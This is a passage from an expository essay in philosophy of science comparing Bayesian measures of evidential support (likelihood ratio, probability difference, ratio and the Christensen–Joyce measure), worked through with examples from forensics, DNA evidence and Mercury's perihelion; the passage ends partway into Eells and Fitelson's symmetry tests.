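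Additivity also determines whether to use the scale of l or of F, which the ranking of cases leaves open. An increasing function of the likelihood ratio that turns every product into a sum has to be a multiple of its logarithm, so the only choice left is the unit. This makes l a candidate for an interval scale, where equal differences represent equal amounts, as on a thermometer. The philosopher Olav Vassend argued in 2015 that l is the only good candidate for an interval measure of support. A defender of d can reply that differences in probability are meaningful too, for instance as changes in the fair price of a bet. So the argument depends on whether we count two likelihood ratios of 3 as equal steps, or two rises of .25 in probability.

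If l is the right scale, it makes sense to average it. Turing did this to judge in advance how well Banburismus would work. He noted that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative, which Good takes as a sign that l is the correct measure. This gives little reason to prefer l to its rivals, since d and r also favour the truth on average.

Good warns against relying on the average weight of evidence alone. If the weight is normally distributed with a mean of 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a factor of 40, it has about a one in six chance of being below 4 decibans, a factor of only 2.5. The evidence also has about a one in 740 chance of favouring the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. He compares weight of evidence to money, which is useful to count but is not an exact substitute for what people want.

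### Modularity and the law of likelihood

Good obtained his result by solving a functional equation, whose unknown is a function instead of a number. The standard methods for solving such equations assume the function is continuous. The computer scientist David Heckerman made a similar assumption when he derived the likelihood ratio in 1988.

The continuity assumption requires infinitely many propositions, because the probabilities must vary over a continuous interval. An urn with ten balls and a fixed number of draws provides only finitely many, so Heckerman's theorem doesn't cover it, although a theory of evidence should handle such a simple case. Joseph Halpern raised this difficulty in 1999 and suggested the reply that a measure of belief should apply uniformly to all domains, not just to one urn. Huber finds continuity reasonable on that reading, but Fitelson would still like axioms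 about evidence.

Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2013) supply such axioms in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*. They prove two theorems, one for the ratio P(H|E)/P(H) and one for the likelihood ratio, and both start from the same two axioms.

*Formality* is the condition that support depends only on P(H and E), P(H) and P(E). These three determine all the other probabilities that involve just H and E.

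*Agreement with the posterior* means that one piece of evidence for a hypothesis supports it more than another if it gives the hypothesis a higher posterior probability, and equally if the posteriors are equal.

The theorems differ only in the third axiom. One uses the *law of likelihood*, under which evidence gives more support to whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, and equal support if both make it equally probable. With this axiom, the only measures left are P(H|E)/P(H) and its increasing functions, including r.

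*Modularity* requires that if E₁ and E₂ are independent given H and given ¬H, then E₁ supports H exactly as much after we learn E₂ as before. If this axiom replaces the law of likelihood, the only measures left are the likelihood ratio and its increasing functions, including l and F.

The proof for the likelihood ratio removes one variable at a time. By formality, support is a function of the likelihood ratio, P(H) and P(E). If two pieces of evidence have different probabilities but the same likelihood ratio for H, they give H the same posterior, since its prior is the same in both cases. They must therefore give H equal support, so support depends only on the likelihood ratio and the prior, not on P(E).

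Modularity then implies that support does not depend on the prior. Suppose we first learn E₂, which is independent of E₁ given H and given ¬H. This changes the probability of H, which is the new prior when we learn E₁, but leaves the likelihoods of E₁ unchanged. Modularity requires the support from E₁ to stay the same, and a suitable E₂ can move the prior from any value to any other. Finally, agreement with the posterior ensures that support increases with the likelihood ratio.

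This proof doesn't require continuity, because each step requires only an example with the right probabilities, which can be built from a few propositions. Crupi and colleagues do require the measure to apply to every probability function that gives no contingent proposition a probability of 0 or 1, but anyone who proposes a general formula already accepts that.

Both theorems fail without the condition of agreement with the posterior. Nozick's measure, P(E|H) − P(E|¬H), violates this condition and satisfies modularity, but it ranks cases differently from l. Halina Mortimer's measure, P(E|H) − P(E), also violates the condition and satisfies the law of likelihood, but it ranks cases differently from r.

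A small example shows that the two third axioms cannot both hold if the first two do. Suppose that E has a probability of .5, and that hypotheses H₁ and H₂, with priors of .5 and .2, each give E a probability of .8. By the law of likelihood, E supports them equally, and P(H|E)/P(H) is 1.6 for both. But the probability of E is .2 if H₁ is false and .425 if H₂ is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4 for H₁ and about 1.9 for H₂.

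Crupi and colleagues do not say which axiom is right. The second theorem still improves the case for l, because it derives the premise that Kemeny and Oppenheim needed, the irrelevance of the prior, from a claim about independent evidence. That claim is attractive in its own right. If a laboratory runs two independent tests on a sample, the result of one does not make the other any more or less reliable. A defender of d can agree that the reliability is unchanged and still say that the later result changes anyone's mind less. Since E₂ changes only the probability of H here, modularity is close to the claim that the prior doesn't matter. The theorem makes that premise easier to examine, but one can still reject it.

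### Playing cards, aircraft and gliders

Fitelson's argument from logicality excludes d and r but not Z. He offers it as part of a revival of Carnap's inductive logic, with support in place of absolute confirmation. He illustrates the difference between entailment and support with playing cards. If a card is the ace of spades, it is a spade, however the deck was shuffled. Learning that a card is a ten or a jack only supports the hypothesis that it is a face card, raising the probability from 3/13 to 1/2. To know that it does so, you also need to know that the usual model of a random draw is correct.

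Fitelson doesn't put much weight on the numbers, because he thinks that claims about whether E supports H at all are the closest analogue of claims about entailment.

José Zalabardo's 2009 argument for the likelihood ratio starts from two examples by George Schlesinger. In the first, a type of aircraft seems extremely safe, with one chance in a billion of crashing on a flight, until an inspection finds a flaw that raises the chance to one in a hundred. In the second, soldiers who land gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, and unusual weather raises it to 27%. Schlesinger and Zalabardo think that the inspection supports the hypothesis of a crash much more than the weather supports the hypothesis of a death. But d is slightly higher for the weather (.01) than for the inspection (.00999). The likelihood ratios are about 10 million for the inspection and 1.05 for the weather.

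This example counts against d but not against r, which also favours the inspection by a wide margin. To exclude r, Zalabardo adds the condition that if two pieces of evidence are equally probable given their respective hypotheses, the one that would be less probable if its hypothesis were false gives more support.

Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New Argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, accept the conclusion but see a tension between its premises. They imagine two hypotheses with priors of 2/3 and 1/10, each with its own evidence. In both cases, the evidence has a probability of 19/20 if its hypothesis is true. If its hypothesis is false, the probability is 1/40 for the first and 1/30 for the second.

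Zalabardo's condition then gives more support to the more probable hypothesis, which has a likelihood ratio of 38, than to the less probable one, which has a ratio of 28.5. But the probability of the first rises only from .67 to .99, while that of the second rises from .10 to .76. If the aircraft example works because the probability of a crash increases many times over, the same intuition should favour the second hypothesis.

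Glass and McCartney therefore limit the condition to a single piece of evidence that bears on two hypotheses. If the evidence is equally probable under both, it gives more support to the hypothesis whose falsity would make the evidence less probable. This is a special case of what Joyce calls the weak likelihood principle, which he considers essential to any Bayesian account of evidence. The measure r violates the principle because it gives the two hypotheses equal scores. Z satisfies it when the evidence supports both hypotheses but not when the evidence counts against both. Z also gives the wrong result for the aircraft and the glider, with .010 for the inspection and .014 for the weather. Of the measures that Glass and McCartney consider, only the likelihood ratio passes every test.

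The weaker condition avoids the tension, but it won't persuade a defender of r. It applies to cases like the one above, where E has a probability of .8 under both hypotheses. The law of likelihood implies that E supports the two hypotheses equally in such cases, so anyone who accepts that law will reject the condition.

Roche's reply, *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, points out a small error and raises a larger problem. The error is that if two hypotheses both rule out the evidence, both likelihood ratios are zero, whatever the other likelihoods are. Requiring P(E|H) to be above zero repairs the condition.

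The larger problem is what "increase in probability" means, and Roche distinguishes four meanings. We can measure the distance of P(H|E) from either P(H) or P(H|¬E), and in each case either absolutely or relative to the largest distance possible. He argues that the likelihood ratio does not measure increase in any of these senses. For example, if evidence proves two hypotheses with priors of .01 and .99, the likelihood ratio is infinite for both, though the probability of the first has risen by .99 and that of the second by .01.

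Roche's argument about relative distance from the prior is more surprising. When a probability rises from .01 to .99, the odds increase by a factor of 9,801. When it rises from about .0000004 to .01, they increase by a factor of more than 23,000. So the likelihood ratio is higher for the evidence in the second case, which leaves the hypothesis very improbable, than for the evidence in the first, which makes it almost certain. Roche constructs a series of cases in which the likelihood ratio grows without limit while the posterior falls toward zero.

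In the aircraft example too, the inspection gets an enormous score but leaves the probability of a crash at .01. Anyone who uses that example against d can hardly object to high scores for hypotheses that remain improbable. The best reply for a defender of l is that support is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds, rather than the amount by which it changes the probability. Roche leaves room for this reply by allowing that the likelihood ratio may measure something other than increase in probability.

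### Evidence in court

Courts provide a practical reason to separate the evidence from the prior. A forensic scientist may know how often a kind of trace is found on innocent people, but should not tell the jury how probable guilt was before the trace was found. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, recommend that scientists report the likelihood ratio, which is already the standard measure in European forensic guidelines. The judge or jury can then combine it with the other evidence. To report d or r, the scientist would need the prior probability of guilt as well as the two likelihoods.

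One of their examples shows what can go wrong without this separation. A town has 10,000 men of suitable age, of whom 200 work underground in a mine. Mineral traces show that one of the miners committed a certain crime, and the police find similar traces on a suspect's clothes. Assume that every miner has them. Of the 9,999 innocent men, 199 have the traces, so the probability of finding them on an innocent man is about .02. But 199 of the 200 men with traces are innocent, so the traces alone leave a 99.5% chance that the suspect is innocent. A careless juror might confuse the two probabilities and conclude that this chance is only 2%.

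The likelihood ratio is about 50, or 17 decibans, and F is .96. These figures correctly describe the evidence as strong. The evidence raises the odds of guilt from 1:9,999 to 1:199, but a jury would still need much more to convict. The same evidence scores only .005 on d.

Taroni and colleagues also list formal reasons for their choice. They repeat the argument from irrelevant evidence in a less complete form. They find that irrelevant evidence changes the sum, product and difference of the likelihoods but not their quotient. They set F aside as hard to interpret.

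Their claim that only l is additive is too strong, because they define additivity so that the score of a later item of evidence takes the earlier ones into account, and d and r are also additive in that sense. They also conclude that there can be no controversy about using the likelihood ratio in court. Their best argument is the division of labour between scientist and jury, which shows what a scientist should report but not that the jurors, who do have priors, are wrong to care how far the evidence should change their minds.

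### When the alternative is a mixture

The division of labour works only if the scientist can calculate P(E|¬H) without anybody's priors. In the mining town this is easy, because one can count the innocent men. It is harder when ¬H covers several rivals, H₁, H₂ and so on. As with general relativity, P(E|¬H) is then an average, weighted by how probable each rival is if H is false:

P(E|¬H) = P(H₁|¬H) × P(E|H₁) + P(H₂|¬H) × P(E|H₂) + …

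Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a stain from a crime scene, and that a match is certain if he left the stain. Suppose also that an unrelated man would match with probability one in a million, and the suspect's brother with probability one in a hundred (both figures are invented).

| Probability that the brother left the stain, if the suspect did not | P(E\|¬H) | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
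| 0 | .000001 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| .001 | .000011 | about 91,000 | 50 |
| .1 | .001 | about 1,000 | 30 |

The laboratory result is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how seriously we take the brother as a suspect, which a DNA test can't determine.

Additivity can also fail when the alternative to H is composite. Suppose that H gives each of two items a probability of .9, and that H has two equally probable rivals, one giving each item .5 and the other giving each .1. The items are independent given H and given each rival. Each item has a likelihood ratio of .9/.3, or 3. But the probability of both is .81 if H is true, and .13, the average of .25 and .01, if H is false. The ratio for the pair is about 6.2 instead of 9. The first item makes the rival that gives .5 more probable relative to the other, so the second item is less surprising if H is false.

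This doesn't contradict the additivity theorem or modularity, because the items are not independent given ¬H. But it means both apply less widely than they might seem to. Good acknowledges that the independence condition usually requires H and ¬H each to be a simple statistical hypothesis, one that assigns definite probabilities to the evidence. He credits the point to the statistician Herman Rubin.

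Rubin also objected that the probability of the evidence is not well defined for a composite hypothesis. Good replied that this is true in non-Bayesian statistics, but that a Bayesian who assigns exact probabilities has a definite value for it. He had already said that the equality of the factor and the likelihood ratio is especially "Bayesian" when either hypothesis is composite. Good's reply is a fair answer to Rubin's objection, but it implies that l depends on some priors. His claim that weight of evidence is independent of the initial probability of the hypothesis holds for P(H) but not for the probabilities of its rivals.

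We can avoid the rivals' priors by comparing hypotheses two at a time. Good has a notation for the weight of evidence in favour of H as compared with a particular rival. In the DNA case, the scientist could report a ratio of 1,000,000 against an unrelated man and 100 against the brother, and leave the jury to judge how plausible each alternative is. Courts already do something like this when the defence puts forward a specific story, such as self-defence. But neither ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports H against all the alternatives taken together.

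Another option is to report a range for the likelihood ratio. P(E|¬H) is a weighted average of the probabilities of the evidence under the rival hypotheses, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. The likelihood ratio in the DNA case is therefore between 100 and 1,000,000, and the match supports the suspect's guilt whatever the weights are.

Sometimes the range is enough to show strong support. Good imagines an urn of 100 balls, some black and some white. Someone draws 90,000 times, replacing the ball after each draw, and gets black 45,300 times. By the usual 5% standard, this departs significantly from an even split. Yet even the next-best mixture, 51 black balls and 49 white, makes the result about 400 times less probable than an even split does. The evidence therefore favours the even split by a factor of at least 400, whatever the prior probabilities of the other 98 mixtures.

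A defender of l can also point out that the rival measures d and r have the same problem. Both depend on P(E), which depends partly on P(E|¬H), so they vary with the priors of the rival hypotheses as well as with the prior of H. Composite alternatives therefore give no reason to prefer d or r to l, but they do weaken the claim that l measures what the evidence contributes apart from prior beliefs. That claim holds for dice, laboratory tests and urns, where the alternatives have known probabilities. For a scientific theory, ¬H also includes theories that nobody has thought of yet. A scientist who doesn't know how probable those theories make the evidence can't calculate the likelihood ratio or even put useful limits on it.

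## The case for differences and ratios of probabilities

Many Bayesians compare the probabilities of the hypothesis itself instead of using the likelihood ratio. Ellery Eells, John Earman, Donald Gillies, Richard Jeffrey and Roger Rosenkrantz use the difference measure, d. John Maynard Keynes, Paul Horwich, J. L. Mackie and Peter Milne use the ratio of posterior to prior, or its logarithm, r. The Christensen–Joyce measure, s, is also a difference between two probabilities, but its main attraction is how it handles evidence that people already know.

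### Support as probability gained

In his entry on Bayes' theorem for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce writes that when scientists say E supports H, they generally mean that learning E would increase the total evidence for H. Suppose P(H) measures the total evidence before we learn E, and P(H|E) the total afterwards. The obvious way to measure E's contribution is then to subtract P(H) from P(H|E). Joyce doesn't think this settles the matter, because we could also measure total evidence by odds, or divide one total by the other.

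Betting gives a practical reason to measure support by the difference d = P(H|E) − P(H). If a ticket pays £100 when H is true and nothing otherwise, its fair price is £100 × P(H), so learning E changes the price by £100 × d. More generally, if the outcome of a choice depends only on whether H is true, learning E changes the expected value of each option by d times the difference between its value if H is true and its value if H is false.

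The dependence on the prior, which Kemeny and Oppenheim wanted to exclude, now looks sensible. We can write d as

d = P(H) × [P(H|E)/P(H) − 1],

where the bracket is the proportional increase in the probability of H. A tenfold increase matters a great deal if H was already a serious possibility, and very little if H was a wild guess. The low scores that d gives at high priors make sense too, since a ticket that already costs £96 can gain at most £4.

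### Support as predictive success

The case for r starts from Bayes' theorem, by which P(H|E)/P(H) equals P(E|H)/P(E). The second ratio compares how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence with how probable the evidence was already. In Joyce's mortality example, a randomly chosen American has a 6% chance of being at least 75, and one who died during 2000 has a 57% chance, so learning of the death makes that age more than nine times as probable. On this view, evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis predicts it better than our background knowledge does.

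r also has an advantage where the likelihood ratio is weakest. Theories that nobody has thought of stop us from calculating r as well as l, but P(E) cancels when we compare two hypotheses on the same evidence:

r for H₁ − r for H₂ = log [P(E|H₁)/P(E|H₂)].

If Einstein's theory gives an observation a probability of .9 and Newton's gives it .3, their degrees of support differ by log 3 on the log-ratio measure. To find this difference, we don't need to know the two theories' priors or what theories not yet proposed would predict. The measures d and l don't allow such a simple comparison.

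### Milne's argument

Milne argued in 1996 that r is "the one true measure of confirmation", because it is the only measure that meets five conditions. Huber (2008), in *Milne’s Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, sets out these conditions roughly as follows.

1. Support is positive if E raises the probability of H, negative if E lowers it, and zero if E makes no difference.
2. Support depends only on the probabilities of H, E and their logical combinations, including conditional probabilities.
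3. If two pieces of evidence are equally probable beforehand, the one that H makes more probable supports H at least as much as the other. If H makes them equally probable, the one that was less probable beforehand supports H at least as much as the other.
4. Suppose we learn E and then either F or G. The difference between the total support in the two cases depends only on the support from E and on the difference between what F and G each contribute once we know E. Also, if E and F together give H zero support, the support from E and the later support from F add up to zero.
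5. If two hypotheses make E equally probable, E supports them equally.

The proof first eliminates the prior of H. Write x for P(E|H) and y for P(E). These two numbers and P(H) determine all the probabilities that condition 2 allows. By condition 5, hypotheses that give E the same probability get the same support from it even if their priors differ. Support is therefore a function f(x, y).

Now suppose we learn E and then F. The probability of both given H is x × P(F|H and E), and the probability of both is y × P(F|E). If we call the two new factors z and w, the support from E and F together is f(xz, yw). By condition 4, the amount that F adds depends only on f(x, y) and f(z, w). If E is irrelevant to H, then x = y and E scores zero, just as a truth of logic would. F must then add what it would have added if we had learned nothing before it, so

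f(xz, xw) = f(z, w).

Multiplying both probabilities by the same number does not change the support, so support depends only on their ratio. (The derivation of F used the irrelevant coin toss for the same purpose.) The support can therefore be written as h(R), where R is the ratio.

When evidence arrives in stages, the ratios multiply. Condition 4, together with the fact that E and F give the same total in either order, reduces the possibilities to

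h(R₁R₂) = h(R₁) + h(R₂) + k × h(R₁) × h(R₂),

where k is a constant. One function of this kind is R − 1, for which k is 1. Suppose the first item doubles the probability of H and the second halves it. Their scores are 1 and −.5, which add up to .5, although H is back where it started. The last part of condition 4 forbids this, so k must be zero. That leaves functions that turn products into sums, and by condition 3 support can't fall as R rises. Only the logarithm is left, apart from a choice of base, and the logarithm of P(E|H)/P(E) is r.

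Only condition 5 rules out r's main rivals, d and l, which both satisfy the other four conditions. Under d, for example, successive changes in probability add up, as condition 4 requires. Condition 5 is also part of the law of likelihood, which Crupi and colleagues later used to derive r without assuming continuity.

Milne calls condition 5 a weak consequence of the likelihood principle, commonly formulated as the claim that the likelihoods express all the information an experimental outcome provides about an unknown quantity. Daniel Steel argues that the principle has more than one meaning, and that Bayesians have a strong argument for one version. But we can accept that the likelihoods of all the hypotheses together carry this information and still reject condition 5, which concerns only the two hypotheses we are comparing.

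A fair die shows why one might want to reject condition 5. Let E be the information that the roll is even, and compare the hypotheses "six" and "even". Both make E certain, so condition 5 requires E to support them equally. Under r it does, since E doubles the probability of each. But E proves that the roll is even and leaves a two-thirds chance that it isn't a six. Condition 5 takes no account of how probable E is if the hypothesis is false, which is 0 for "even" and 2/5 for "six".

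Huber shows that if P(E|¬H) replaces P(E) throughout Milne's conditions, the same proof yields l instead of r. The new version of condition 5 requires that two hypotheses receive equal support from their respective evidence when P(E|H) is the same for both and P(E|¬H) is too. The measure r violates this version, just as l violates Milne's. Both measures compare P(E|H) with another probability by taking the logarithm of a ratio, but r uses P(E) and l uses P(E|¬H). Equivalently, r compares the probability of H before and after the evidence, while l compares its odds.

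Huber concludes that we can learn from arguments of this kind what each measure focuses on, but not what we should focus on. That seems a fair objection to Milne's claim to have found the one true measure. A condition that is convincing on its own can still give someone a reason to prefer a measure, but condition 5 is hard to find convincing after the example of the die.

Huber also replies to Fitelson's complaint that Milne's proof relies on continuity. There are uncountably many ways to assign probabilities to even a few propositions, and a measure of support should apply to every such assignment. But Milne also assumes that the possible degrees of support fill an unbroken interval, and Huber grants that this assumption needs its own defence.

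### Tacked-on claims and long shots

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999), Fitelson examines two objections to r. One concerns hypotheses with irrelevant additions. If H entails E, then so does H together with any other claim X. Both hypotheses make E certain, so both have a ratio of 1/P(E), and according to r, E supports them equally, however implausible X is.

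Suppose that H has a prior probability of .2 and entails E, which has a probability of .5. Let X be the claim that a certain ticket will win a 100-ticket raffle unrelated to H or E.

| | H | H and X |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | .2 | .002 |
| Posterior | .4 | .004 |
| d | .2 | .002 |
| P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | 2 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio, for l | 2.67 | 2.004 |

A defender of r can answer that r measures how well the hypothesis predicts E, and the raffle makes no difference to that. Adding X still lowers the posterior, which is only .004 for H and X. This answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it must also accept the verdict about the die, because both verdicts follow from condition 5.

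The rival measures are also imperfect when X is added. The likelihood ratio falls, but never below 2 in this example, however improbable X is. Under d, support falls a hundredfold, which seems appropriate for an irrelevant addition, but it would fall just as far for a relevant one that was equally improbable given H, because d is proportional to the prior when H entails E.

Before Fitelson's paper, Glymour (1980) made a similar complaint in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*. He was criticizing Rosenkrantz's proposal to identify support with average likelihood, which is the probability a theory gives the data, averaged over the values its parameters can take. Under that proposal too, a theory with superfluous parts gets as much support as the theory without them.

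The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to r by comparing a hypothesis whose probability rises from .09 to .9 with one whose probability rises from .00009 to .0009. Both probabilities increase tenfold, so r scores them equally, but d is .81 for the first and .00081 for the second. A ticket that pays £100 if the first hypothesis is true rises in value by £81, while the same ticket on the second rises by about 8 pence. *Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen 1999) gives a version in which r ranks a rise from .0001 to .001 above a rise from .1 to .9, because the first is a tenfold increase and the second only ninefold.

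Schlesinger, by contrast, used his example of aircraft and gliders to argue for the ratio, which is far higher for the aircraft, while d is almost the same for both. A defender of d can reply that a ticket paying £100 if the disaster happens would gain about £1 in value in either case. For anyone placing a bet, the two pieces of evidence are worth about the same, even if one is much more startling.

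Fitelson objects that intuitions like these beg the question. Someone who finds Sober's example obvious is probably already thinking of support as the amount by which a probability rises, and someone who finds Schlesinger's obvious is probably thinking of it as the factor by which the probability rises.

The likelihood ratio gives the intuitive answer in both disputes. The odds increase by a factor of 91 in Sober's first case and about 10 in the second, and they increase far more for the aircraft than for the gliders. This favors the likelihood ratio somewhat if the same people have both intuitions. But it also has awkward cases, such as Roche's series, in which it keeps growing while the posterior falls toward zero. Christensen suspects that the ordinary notion of how much E supports H is indeterminate.

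### Evidence that everyone already knows

Christensen has a different complaint, that none of d, r and l solves the problem of old evidence. Scientists often argue for a new theory from evidence they have long had. Glymour mentions Copernicus, who relied on centuries of observations, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established. The best-known example is Einstein's 1915 explanation of why Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian theory could account for. Other physicists found Einstein's argument very forceful, and Glymour suspects that the British would not have mounted the eclipse expedition of 1919 without it.

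Let E be Mercury's anomalous motion and H general relativity. If a physicist in 1915 is already certain of E, her posterior for H equals her prior, so d and r are both zero. If neither H nor ¬H has a probability of zero, E is also certain given each, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and l is zero. All three measures therefore imply that E gave H no support, even though the argument from Mercury's motion was one of the most persuasive in the history of physics.

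It doesn't help much to say that nobody should be completely certain of an observation. Suppose that P(E) is .99, P(H) is .75, and H entails E. The posterior is .75/.99, or about .758, so d is only .008. Christensen calculates that P(E|¬H) must be .96, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. These are the highest values that either measure can take for that prior and that P(E).

A natural reply is to ask how much E would have supported H for someone who didn't yet know E. This works well for a coin, because we can use the probabilities from just before the toss. But Glymour points out that no single event made Mercury's anomaly certain. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both relied on an approximation that might have produced the whole anomaly. In 1912, Eric Doolittle used a method without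 that weakness and got almost the same value as Newcomb. It isn't clear which of these dates the physicist should go back to, or what else she would have believed at the time. Glymour adds that scientists who judged theories this way would first have to know a great deal of history.

Another reply is that physicists did learn something in 1915, that general relativity entails the anomaly. A perfect logician would have seen this as soon as she understood the theory, but real physicists had to work it out, and doing so could raise their confidence in the theory. Glymour thinks this is close to the truth, though he doubts that entailment alone is the connection that matters.

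Christensen thinks it solves only half of the problem. It may explain how old evidence can change someone's mind, but we also want to know how strongly one current belief supports another. Even a perfect logician who has always revised her beliefs correctly can be nearly certain of some evidence and rely on it heavily.

Eells suggested that E is evidence for H if learning E once raised the probability of H, and Earman agreed. Christensen objects with the example of a man who wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds droppings, which make him almost certain that they do, and then a shed antler, which can hardly make him more certain. Afterwards, the droppings and the antler seem equally good evidence. But if we measure support by how much each discovery raised his confidence at the time, almost all of it comes from the droppings, only because he found them first.

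### Support received and support to come

Christensen's diagnosis is that d measures only how much more support E could give if we became certain of it. It leaves out the support that H already gets from our present confidence in E. To measure that part, we can compare the present probability of H with what it would be if E were false. The two parts are

support received = P(H) − P(H|¬E)

support to come = P(H|E) − P(H) = d.

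When we add them, P(H) cancels and leaves P(H|E) − P(H|¬E), which is s.

The prior is the average P(E)P(H|E) + P(¬E)P(H|¬E), so subtracting it from P(H|E) leaves d = P(¬E) × s, which is the earlier formula, s = d/P(¬E), rearranged. The rest of s, P(E) × s, is the support H has already received. If we are 90% confident of E, H has already received 90% of the support and the other 10% is still to come.

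One of Christensen's examples is a die that has landed out of sight. H is the hypothesis that the number is odd, and E is the information that it is three or less. P(H|E) is 2/3 and P(H|¬E) is 1/3. Suppose that someone becomes more and more confident of E, perhaps because of reports from people who can see the die, while these two conditional probabilities stay the same. (This way of revising beliefs is called Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey.)

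| P(E) | P(H) | Support received | Support to come, d | Likelihood ratio, for l | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .167 | .167 | 2 | .333 |
| .90 | .63 | .300 | .033 | 1.16 | .333 |
| .99 | .66 | .330 | .003 | 1.02 | .333 |

As P(E) approaches 1, d and P(¬E) shrink in proportion, so their ratio stays at 1/3. In the last row, d is about a hundredth of s because P(¬E) is about 0.01.

The same calculation applies to Mercury. Suppose that a physicist gives the anomaly a probability of .999 and would give general relativity a probability of .3 if she were certain of the anomaly. If general relativity entails the anomaly, the theory's probability given that there is no anomaly is zero. Then d is .0003, but s is .3.

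When P(E) is 1, s is undefined on the usual definition of conditional probability, because s is d divided by P(¬E) and both are zero. Christensen limits s to cases where P(E) is below 1, and thinks that an ideal reasoner would never be completely certain of anything but a truth of logic. Joyce extends s to cases where P(E) is 1 by using a special kind of conditional probability, which describes how confident someone would be in H if she turned out to be wrong about E.

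### The reply to Christensen and Joyce

Eells and Fitelson replied in 2000 that s can be higher for the evidence that leaves the hypothesis less probable. In the earlier example, the hypothesis had a prior of .50, and s was higher for the evidence that would raise it to .75 than for the evidence that would raise it to .80. If the first piece of evidence were false, the probability would fall to about .04, but if the second were false, it would fall only to .47.

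According to Climenhaga's *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation* (2012), Eells and Fitelson's only argument for ranking by posteriors is that many Bayesian solutions to other problems depend on it. One such problem is the ravens paradox, a puzzle about whether a white shoe supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A defender of s could answer that those solutions are wrong. Fitelson himself warned in 1999 against accepting them until someone gave a compelling reason to prefer the measures they depend on.

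Climenhaga therefore offers a direct argument. You are chasing a murderer who may have fled through a forest, and you find the murder weapon there. You can radio the police chief either that the weapon is in the forest or that it is in sector 12, one of the forest's 100 equal sectors. The prior probability that the murderer went through the forest is .5. If he did, the weapon has a .7 chance of being in the forest, and if he didn't, a .001 chance. If the weapon is in the forest, it is equally likely to be in any sector. Both reports raise the probability of the forest route to .9986, but s is .77 for the vaguer report and .50 for the more precise one. The sector number should not affect the degree of support, and it doesn't under d, r or l.

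Climenhaga also considers a defence of s, suggested to him by Christensen, that evidence may support a hypothesis by removing the doubts that would arise if the evidence were false. The weapon's absence from the whole forest would have raised serious doubt, while its absence from sector 12 would have raised little. But a weapon in sector 12 is also in the forest, so the more precise report removes the serious doubt too.

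Limiting s to pieces of evidence that don't entail each other doesn't help. A report that the weapon is somewhere in sectors 1 to 10 is incompatible with the report about sector 12 and leads to the same posterior, yet s is .52 for the first report and .50 for the second. Climenhaga concludes that we should reject s for all purposes. He also rejects evidence symmetry, a condition that s satisfies and that Eells and Fitelson (2002) oppose on other grounds.

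The conclusion is a little too strong. Joyce's tables in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy list s as the "effective" increment of evidence, alongside other kinds of increment. Whether the weapon is in the forest at all makes more difference than whether it is in sector 12, and s captures this. But the police chief already has the report and wants to know how strongly it supports the forest route, which s measures poorly.

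Old evidence is also a problem for s. When H entails E, P(H|¬E) is zero, so s equals P(H|E), which is close to P(H) if E is almost certain. Every well-established consequence of a theory then gives it nearly the same support. If the physicist's probability for general relativity is .3, Mercury's anomaly supports it to a degree of about .3, and so does any familiar fact about falling apples that the theory entails. Earman had rejected s because of a version of this problem in which E is completely certain.

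Christensen traces the trouble to the fact that s doesn't reflect whether we treat a proposition as evidence or as background. Suppose that a die has landed out of sight and that the hypothesis is "six". At first, s is 1/3 for "even" and 1/2 for "a multiple of three". A trusted witness then reports that the number is even, which raises the probability of "even" to .99. Now s is still 1/3 for "even" but jumps to .99 for "a multiple of three", because an even multiple of three has to be a six. This would be reasonable if the die had only the numbers two, four and six on it. On an ordinary die, we feel that "even" already provides part of the support for "six". The probabilities are almost the same in both cases, but we treat "even" as background in the first and as evidence in the second.

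The deer example raises a worse problem. Suppose that the man starts with a probability of .5 that there are deer in the wood, and that droppings or an antler at a particular spot would each make him almost certain. Each then has an s of about .5. When he finds the droppings, their score doesn't change, but the antler's falls almost to zero because deer are now probable with or without it. When he finds the antler too, the droppings' score also falls almost to zero. He now has two excellent reasons to be almost certain that there are deer, but neither gives much support as measured by s.

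We can't easily repair this by changing the probabilities we start from. If we remove only the antler from what the man knows, the droppings still make deer almost certain, so the antler still adds little. If we remove everything he has ever learned, he no longer knows that deer shed antlers. We have to remove his specific evidence about this wood and keep his general knowledge about deer, but his degrees of belief don't distinguish the two. Christensen therefore recommends s as a tool for understanding confirmation and doesn't claim that it is a correct account. If we could separate the two, we could calculate d, r or l from his general knowledge alone, and the droppings and the antler would each substantially support the presence of deer without our needing s.

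## Eells and Fitelson's test by symmetry

Most of the objections to r and s so far depend on particular numbers, and a defender of either measure can often reply that the numbers are right for what it measures. In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson propose a simpler test. They take a hypothesis and a piece of evidence, negate one or both or swap them, and ask whether the degree of support should stay the same. They think the answers are mostly easy and rule out all but a few of the measures in the literature.

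### The four symmetries

Write c(H, E) for the degree to which E supports H under a measure c, with negative values when E counts against H.

| Symmetry | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence symmetry | c(H, E) = −c(H, ¬E) | E supports H exactly as much as ¬E counts against H |
| Hypothesis symmetry | c(H, E) = −c(¬H, E) | E supports H exactly as much as E counts against ¬H |
| Commutativity | c(H, E) = c(E, H) | E supports H exactly as much as H supports E |
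| Total symmetry | c(H, E) = c(¬H, ¬E) | E supports H exactly as much as ¬E supports ¬H |

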